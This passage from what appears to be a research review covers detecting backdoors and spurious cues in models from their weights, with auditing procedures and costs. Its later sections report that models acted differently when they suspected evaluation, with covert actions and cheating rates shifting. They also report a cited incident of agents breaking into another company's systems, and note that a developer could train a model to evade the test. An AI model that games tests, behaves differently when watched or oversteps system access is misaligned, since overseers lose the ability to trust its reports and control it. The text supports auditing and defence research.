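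Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found that signs of a backdoor in the weights can disappear when the base model changes. Lelle planted a backdoor in adapters that detect malicious prompts, so that they called any prompt harmless if it referred to a certain technical document. With a base model of 1.5 billion parameters, 25 poisoned examples were enough, about 4% of the training set, and the adapter's accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95%.

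Lelle's best weight-level statistic measures how much the size of the update varies across the 196 matrices that the adapter changes. On this base model, it perfectly separated 30 backdoored adapters from four clean ones, with an AUC of 1. (AUC is the probability that a random backdoored adapter scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance.) On a 7-billion-parameter base model from the same family, the AUC fell to about 0.65, and no other statistic of this kind got above 0.70.

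The reason is random variation between training runs. On the smaller model, the backdoor shifted the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters. On the larger model, it shifted the statistic by only a quarter of a standard deviation, less than changing the random seed did. The right cut-off also depended on the adapter's rank. The cut-off for rank 16 missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every adapter at rank 32.

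Lelle's results do not contradict the 100% accuracy, because Lelle tested one statistic at a time and used a larger base model. But they make it unsafe to assume that the same 20 statistics would work on larger models. The 100% accuracy is also provisional because there were only four clean adapters per base model. Lelle's alternative is to run the adapter on prompts with various prefixes and look for unusual answers, and this worked on the larger model without adjustment.

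### Writing the missing test examples

The final type of detector is behavioural and makes its own shifted test data. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) show a language model batches of training texts without their labels and ask it for surface patterns that a classifier might exploit. For each pattern, the language model also writes a short piece of code that tests whether a text contains it. For example, if the pattern is "the hypothesis contains a negation", the code would look for words such as "not" and "never".

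A statistical test then checks which patterns are correlated with a particular label, first on one part of the training data and again on another. This shows only which cues are available to a classifier. For example, the word "never" is correlated with the contradiction label in MNLI, but a given classifier may not have learned to use it. UNMASK has two further steps to check whether the classifier uses the cue.

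The first screens cues using exceptions in the training data. For a negation cue, the exceptions are sentence pairs that contain a negation but whose correct label is not "contradiction". If the classifier answers "contradiction" more often on these pairs than on pairs without a negation, the cue passes to the next step.

In that step, a language model edits texts to remove the cue and keep the meaning. For instance, "The man is not awake" might become "The man is asleep". The code for the pattern checks that the cue is gone, and a different language model checks that the correct label has not changed. If either check fails, the editing model gets feedback and tries again. Ravuru and Srivastava then compare the classifier's probability for the suspected label before and after the edit. They count the cue as used if removing it lowers that probability significantly, by at least 3 percentage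 points on average.

On MNLI, the first stages left ten patterns, including three versions of word overlap. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six. Three patterns linked to contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa, a difference that analyzing the dataset alone cannot reveal. Neither model used the pattern of "always" in the premise and "never" in the hypothesis, although it had one of the strongest links to a label. Reducing the models' reliance on the confirmed cues raised BERT's accuracy from about 52% to 65% on HANS, a diagnostic set that the method had not used to find the cues.

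In a check of 100 accepted edits, only 94 kept the correct label. When a text contains several of the cues, the editor removes them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for any one of them. UNMASK can find only cues that a line of code can express, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or style.

More seriously, if a cue is right in every training example, the screen has no exceptions to test, so a cue like Lubana and colleagues' box would never reach the editing step. An auditor could skip the screen in such cases but would have to generate more edits. BEE does not have this problem, but its results are for a classifier that the investigator trained, whereas UNMASK tests the suspect model itself.

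### Predicting the cue before training

It may also be possible to predict which of two cues a model will learn. Researchers tried this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, by training classifiers on texts in which two features always occurred together. In one case, one class contained only Spanish texts with code, and the other contained only English prose. Tests on English texts with code and on Spanish prose showed that the classifier had learned to classify by language.

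The researchers did this for 663 pairs drawn from 37 features and gave each feature a single strength rating, as in chess. The difference between two ratings predicts which feature the classifier will follow, and how firmly. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole model, ratings calculated without a given pair still correctly predicted, about 92% of the time, which of its two features the classifier would follow. Language and odd spellings were strong features, while whether a text contains a lie was among the weakest.

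Theorem 1 assumes a measure of which attribute training prefers, and ratings like these could supply it. The ratings require tests on shifted data, but only once for each feature, and an auditor could reuse them for any pair of rated features. They forecast the result of a type of training run. The hundred BERT models had the same training data but differed widely on HANS, so a single forecast would be wrong for many of them. When two features had similar strength, retraining on the same data sometimes changed which one the model relied on.

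### What each method requires

| Method | Suspect's weights | Training data | Reference models | A named cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting models by their barriers | All of them, for every model | Not needed, but labelled in-distribution examples are | Many models of the same design, a few with known heuristics | Not needed to form the groups |
| Barrier to one reference model | All of them | Not needed, but labelled in-distribution examples are | At least one with a known heuristic | Needed to choose the reference |
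| BEE | Output layer, if it sits on an embedding model like CLIP | Needed | None | Not needed, but captions must mention the cue |
| *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* | The whole network, to train a second output layer | Examples with labels for the cue | Separate networks for the null distribution | Needed |
| Classifier of LoRA adapters | The adapter | Not needed | About 500 labelled adapters for each base model | Not needed, but similar backdoors are |
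| UNMASK | Not needed, only the model's probabilities | Needed | None | Not needed |
| Feature strength | Not needed | Knowledge of which features coincide | Many classifiers, trained once to obtain the ratings | Both features |

Among these methods, only sorting models by their barriers can detect an ordinary spurious cue without the training data or a named cue. This advantage is limited, because much of UNMASK would also work on a fresh labelled sample from the same source as the training data. UNMASK's screen would lose the most reliability, since MNLI's usual validation set probably contains too few exceptions to the word-overlap rule to compare rates. UNMASK's edits need no exceptions.

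An investigator who has the training data seems to have little reason to start with barriers. BEE and UNMASK return a phrase or a rule that a person can check, while a barrier shows only that two models differ. Barriers would be more useful to a developer who had trained many models, could not test each one thoroughly, and needed to choose which to examine.

The hundred BERT models would be a good place to try the two approaches together. UNMASK's edits could measure how strongly each model relies on each of the nine cues UNMASK confirmed for BERT. Comparing these measurements would test whether word overlap is the main difference between the two clusters. It might also explain why the models that rely most on matching words do better on the constituent heuristic.

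## Whether an auditor could use the test

An auditor might have to find out whether a company's BERT model, fine-tuned on MNLI, relies on matching words. The published experiments either compare models whose heuristics are already known or sort whole populations of models, but an auditor could combine parts of them to test a single model.

### The steps

1. Obtain the suspect's weights and about 500 labelled examples from the same source as its training data.
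2. Obtain the pretrained checkpoint that the suspect started from, its training data and its training settings, and fine-tune about 20 reference models with different random seeds. The settings must match, because a different batch size or learning rate can create or remove a barrier.
3. Label the references, which means finding out which heuristic each one follows.
4. Check that the units of all the models are in the same order. Models from one checkpoint should need no reordering. References from anywhere else would need permutation alignment, which can leave a barrier of its own.
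5. Measure the loss at eleven evenly spaced points on the line from the suspect to each reference, and calculate the convexity gaps.
6. Decide which group of references the suspect belongs to, if any.

The last step needs a standard of comparison, since what counts as a large gap depends on the task and architecture. The auditor can get one by also measuring the gaps among the references. They can then estimate the error rate by leaving out each reference in turn, assigning it to a group by its gaps to the other nineteen, and counting the mistakes. With so few references, this estimate is imprecise. If ten references ignore the cue and the rule misplaces none of them, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level.

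### What it costs

Measuring one suspect against 20 references takes $20\times11\times512=112{,}640$ forward passes (runs of one example through a network). Juneja and colleagues used 114 GPU-hours for the 4,950 pairs among a hundred BERT models, or about 83 seconds per pair. At that speed, the auditor's 20 lines take less than half an hour on one GPU. The 190 lines among the references take another four and a half hours, but the auditor only needs to measure them once.

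Training the references takes far more compute. Juneja and colleagues report about 500 GPU-hours for their hundred duplicate-question models, so 20 would take about 100, some 200 times as long as measuring one suspect. The compute needed depends heavily on the size of the training set. The 48 acceptability models, which had much less data, took about 10 GPU-hours in total, so 20 of them would take about four.

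An auditor can reuse the references for every suspect that comes from the same checkpoint and recipe. For a hundred suspects, the whole procedure would take about 1.5 GPU-hours per suspect, based on the compute figures for the duplicate-question task.

Twenty references may be too few, however. Only 12 of the hundred MNLI models fell into the word-matching basin. If 12% of new runs did the same, a set of 20 would contain no word matcher about 8% of the time and at most one about 29% of the time. With only one word matcher, the auditor would have no gaps within that group to compare the suspect's gaps with. Fifty references would reduce the chance of having at most one to about 1%, but would take 250 GPU-hours for a dataset the size of QQP.

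### Labelling the references

Clustering does not label the groups. The gaps may put seventeen references in one group and three in the other, but the auditor cannot tell from them which group matches words. Someone has to run at least a few members of each group on shifted data, so the method still requires such data, but for testing the references instead of the suspect.

The test is pointless for word matching, because anyone who can label the references with HANS can also run the suspect model on the 5,000 HANS pairs where word matching gives the wrong answer. That takes less than a twentieth of the forward passes and measures the suspect's accuracy directly. The connectivity test only assigns the suspect to a group, and group membership accounted for only about 29% of the variation in that accuracy among the BERT models.

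Other ways of labelling the references have similar problems. An auditor could label them without a hand-built diagnostic set by using the exceptions in the training data, which Ravuru and Srivastava use to screen for shortcuts, but could label the suspect the same way. The auditor could also plant the cue in the references' training data, so that each reference's heuristic is known. This requires guessing the cue, and the references' training data would then differ from the suspect's, which can produce a barrier even if the models use the same features.

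Moving the need for shifted data still helps in some situations:

- Someone may hold a private test set. Imagine a hospital with patient records that would expose a shortcut in a diagnostic model, but which it may not share. The hospital could test the references once and publish only the labels. An auditor could then examine any number of suspects from the same checkpoint without seeing the records, and the developers would not have to send their models to the hospital.
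- Testing each model may be expensive, for example because people have to judge its answers. A developer with a hundred fine-tuned versions of one checkpoint could test five from each group and examine the rest only if the five disagree. If an automatic test takes seconds, there is nothing to save.
- The model may still be training. Its behaviour at an early checkpoint may not match its final behaviour, so a direct test could mislead, while its basin might already be settled. Juneja and colleagues regard early detection as important for practical methods, though the checkpoints they compared were not very early.

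The test does not help with a cue that nobody has guessed and that all the reference models share. None of the hundred BERT models got more than 4% of HANS's passive sentences right. The cause of that failure could not split them into groups, and a suspect model that joined the main group would look normal. If the reference models do split, the auditor still has to work out what distinguishes the groups.

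The test also does not help when no available reference model started from the same weights as the suspect model. This happens if the developer trained the suspect model from scratch or will not release its starting checkpoint. A barrier is then likely whichever cue the suspect model uses.

### Reading the result

A line to a single reference can have four results.

| Result | What it supports | What else could produce it |
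|---|---|---|
| No barrier to a reference that relies on the cue | The suspect probably relies on it too. If the reference is the suspect's own earlier version, the repair probably failed. | A training recipe that keeps all runs in one basin, whatever they learn |
| Barrier to a reference that relies on the cue | The two models differ in some way. | Training noise, another feature, or a suspect that still responds to the cue but differently |
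| No barrier to a reference that ignores the cue | The suspect may ignore it too, but this is weak support. | The same kind of recipe, or a hidden trigger that ordinary examples do not contain |
| Barrier to a reference that ignores the cue | There is reason to test the suspect for the cue. | Training noise, another feature, or failed alignment |

None of these results is enough for an auditor to conclude that a model doesn't rely on spurious cues. The backdoored image classifiers show this most clearly, because on clean images there was almost no barrier between models that nearly always followed the trigger and models that almost never did.

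The result is safer to interpret if the auditor has both cue-reliant and cue-free reference models. If the suspect connects only to the cue-reliant group, reliance on the cue is the simplest explanation, since a recipe that connects all models would have connected it to both groups. If it connects only to the cue-free group, that is the best evidence the test can give that the suspect ignores the cue. If it connects to both, the auditor should check whether the groups connect to each other, because if they do, the test cannot distinguish them. A suspect that connects to neither is like the one outlier among the acceptability models, which did better than the rest on new sources.

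Cue-free references may not exist, though. The best of the hundred BERT models got 55% of the HANS word-overlap exceptions right, so an auditor who trained references in the ordinary way would have only models that rely on the cue to different degrees. The test would then show which of them the suspect model resembles.

### When shortcuts are rare

Nobody has measured the test's error rates on models whose heuristics the investigators did not already know, so the rates in this example are invented. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 models, 20 of which rely on a particular shortcut, and the test flags 80% of those 20 and 10% of the other 980. It would raise 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so about 86% of its alarms would be false.

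In general, if a share $p$ of models rely on the shortcut, the test catches a share $s$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the rest, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{sp}{sp+f(1-p)}$$

With $s=0.8$ and $p=0.02$, the false-alarm rate $f$ would have to be about 1.6% for even half the alarms to be correct. To show a rate that low, an auditor would need to find no false alarms among roughly 180 cue-free models, nine times the 20 references in the procedure above.

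Common shortcuts are much easier to test for. If 300 of the 1,000 models rely on the cue, the same test raises 240 correct alarms and 70 false ones. Word matching in BERT is a common shortcut. Rare shortcuts are more like accidental backdoors, and for these an alarm could only be a reason to look more closely. That could still be useful, because in the example the auditor would examine 114 models instead of 1,000 and miss four of the twenty that rely on the cue.

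### Access to the weights

The test requires access to the model's weights, which is hard for outside auditors to get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies often restrict external evaluators to black-box access, which means sending the model inputs and reading its outputs. White-box access includes the model's internals, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts the weights among them. It describes white-box access as currently very limited and notes that access in general depends on the developer's discretion.

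The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access and match the highest, full white-box access, to the Code's most demanding standard, which it calls "more innovative". They also note that two outside evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An auditor with a week would have to train the references in that time.

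Anyone who has a model's weights can also run it on any input, so lack of access is a poor reason to choose this test over a behavioural one. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe an investigation in which behavioural tests were unavailable. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers investigated for six days at OpenAI's offices but could not query the main model involved. A company that will not let investigators query a model is unlikely to give them its weights.

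The developer may be able to allow the test without handing over the suspect's weights. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let evaluators use some white-box tools without receiving the parameters, and a connectivity test would suit such an interface. The auditor would upload the references, and the developer's server would average each one with the suspect's weights and return eleven losses per reference. These losses would reveal little about the weights.

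The auditor would then have to trust that the server had used the right model. Goyal and colleagues studied a similar kind of cheating, in which a developer answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, and found that access to the model's internals was decisive for detecting it. A developer who knew the references could also train the suspect model to evade the test. Lubana and colleagues' fine-tuning method raises the loss on the line to a chosen model, and the developer could presumably adapt it to lower the loss instead. The auditor should therefore keep the references secret, but could not do so after uploading them.

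Goyal and colleagues' work also suggests how many labelled models an auditor's tool may need. They built their tools by training a small network, called a probe, on audits whose correct answers were known. Their fairness audit estimates how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. Each classifier provides only one example of such a difference, so they trained 1,650 classifiers for this audit. They trained 1,500 for the cheating audit. The models were tiny, which made it practical to train so many.

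A study of fairness audits found that more data and computing power improved the estimates more than deeper access did, but it did not cover shortcuts. If the same is true of shortcuts, then when a company refuses to share a model's weights, an auditor would do better to ask for more test data than to keep pressing for the weights.

### Models that recognize tests

Behavioural tests may also be available but untrustworthy, because a model can recognize a test and behave differently during it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reports that in 96% of runs of one such test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

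Several experiments have found that a model's behaviour changes when it considers that it might be in a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports one on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed the passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

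In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the results very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work.

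*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted the results in opposite directions. Some of the gap therefore comes from models misjudging what a test is for, and clearer tests might reduce it.

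It is also unclear how much evaluation awareness changes the behaviour of the newest models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic scored 43% of its audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2 as showing that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, but said little or nothing about how much the behaviour changed or in which direction.

A connectivity test would avoid part of this problem. It uses ordinary examples, which contain no sign of a test, and most of the networks it runs are weighted averages that nobody has trained or deployed. To affect the result, a model would have to behave differently on ordinary data.

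However, the models that recognize tests are general language models and agents, while the experiments that link barriers to spurious cues used small classifiers. A BERT model that sorts sentence pairs cannot reason about whether someone is evaluating it. The strongest reason for wanting a weight-based test therefore applies to models for which nobody has shown that this test works.

Evaluators who want to look inside advanced models are asking for other tools. Apollo Research recommends access to the model's reasoning, its activations (the signals inside the network as it runs), fine-tuning, and ways of suppressing the model's internal representation of being tested. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on interviews with 25 experts and concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention. It examines five sources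 of evidence about a model (its behaviour, written reasoning, activations and circuits, memory architecture, and honesty training) but does not include comparisons of the weights of related models.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is not enough and that outside evaluators need the same access as employees. Evaluators with that access could obtain the materials a connectivity test needs, including the starting checkpoint, the training settings and other runs from the same checkpoint, which outsiders rarely get.

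### Extending the test to general language models

An auditor could reasonably try the test. Developers often fine-tune many versions of one pretrained model, so the references would already exist, with their units in matching order. The auditor could also measure a language model's loss, or how badly it predicts the next word, on any text. Cheng and Amiri have measured barriers between unlearned language models with up to about 8 billion parameters, so the measurement itself is feasible.

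The main obstacle is that a general model has no single task. An MNLI classifier has one loss, and word matching is a heuristic for reducing it. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user believes also follows a heuristic, but the loss on ordinary text doesn't measure how well it answers users. Much of a modern model's training uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own outputs and has no fixed set of labelled examples for measuring a loss.

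The shortcut's small effect on the average loss is a less serious problem for the test than it seems. The effect was also small in BERT, and BERT's barriers still appeared on ordinary examples.

A greater difficulty is that a general model follows many heuristics at once, while a barrier is one number for each pair of models. If a model could follow or not follow each of ten heuristics independently, there would be 1,024 combinations, and 20 references could cover only a few. A barrier between two models could come from a difference in any of the ten, or in knowledge or style. Even on MNLI alone, where word overlap was the obvious candidate, it probably accounted for only part of the difference between the basins.

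An auditor could treat the model as a classifier by giving it MNLI pairs, measuring the loss on its one-word answers, and using that loss to compute the barriers. The result would cover only that task, and choosing the task already requires some idea of where the shortcut is. It is also unclear whether the models would form groups. The RoBERTa models, which had more pretraining than BERT, formed no clear clusters, and general language models see far more text than either. More pretraining may not be the reason, though, because RoBERTa's training objective and settings also differed slightly from BERT's.

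Nobody appears to have published an attempt to detect a general language model's reliance on spurious cues from its barriers. Juneja and colleagues suggested language modelling as a next step, since researchers already have tests of whether a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. They also wanted to test more varied tasks to see how consistently basins match heuristics.

The closest recent work on weights, *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), looks for the cue in $\Delta W$, the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, rather than in the model's position in weight space. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the directions in the weights that correspond to a spurious factor can be recovered from $\Delta W$ alone. Statistical noise in the estimate vanishes as the amount of data grows, but a fixed bias remains.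 This bias is smaller for more complex tasks and for more surprising correlations.

This method needs the starting checkpoint but no references, and it does not have to find a barrier. Its guarantee does not hold for natural correlations, where a shortcut is hardest to tell from a proper feature. An auditor can always compute the strongest directions in the update, but a person still has to inspect them and judge whether they represent a spurious correlation.
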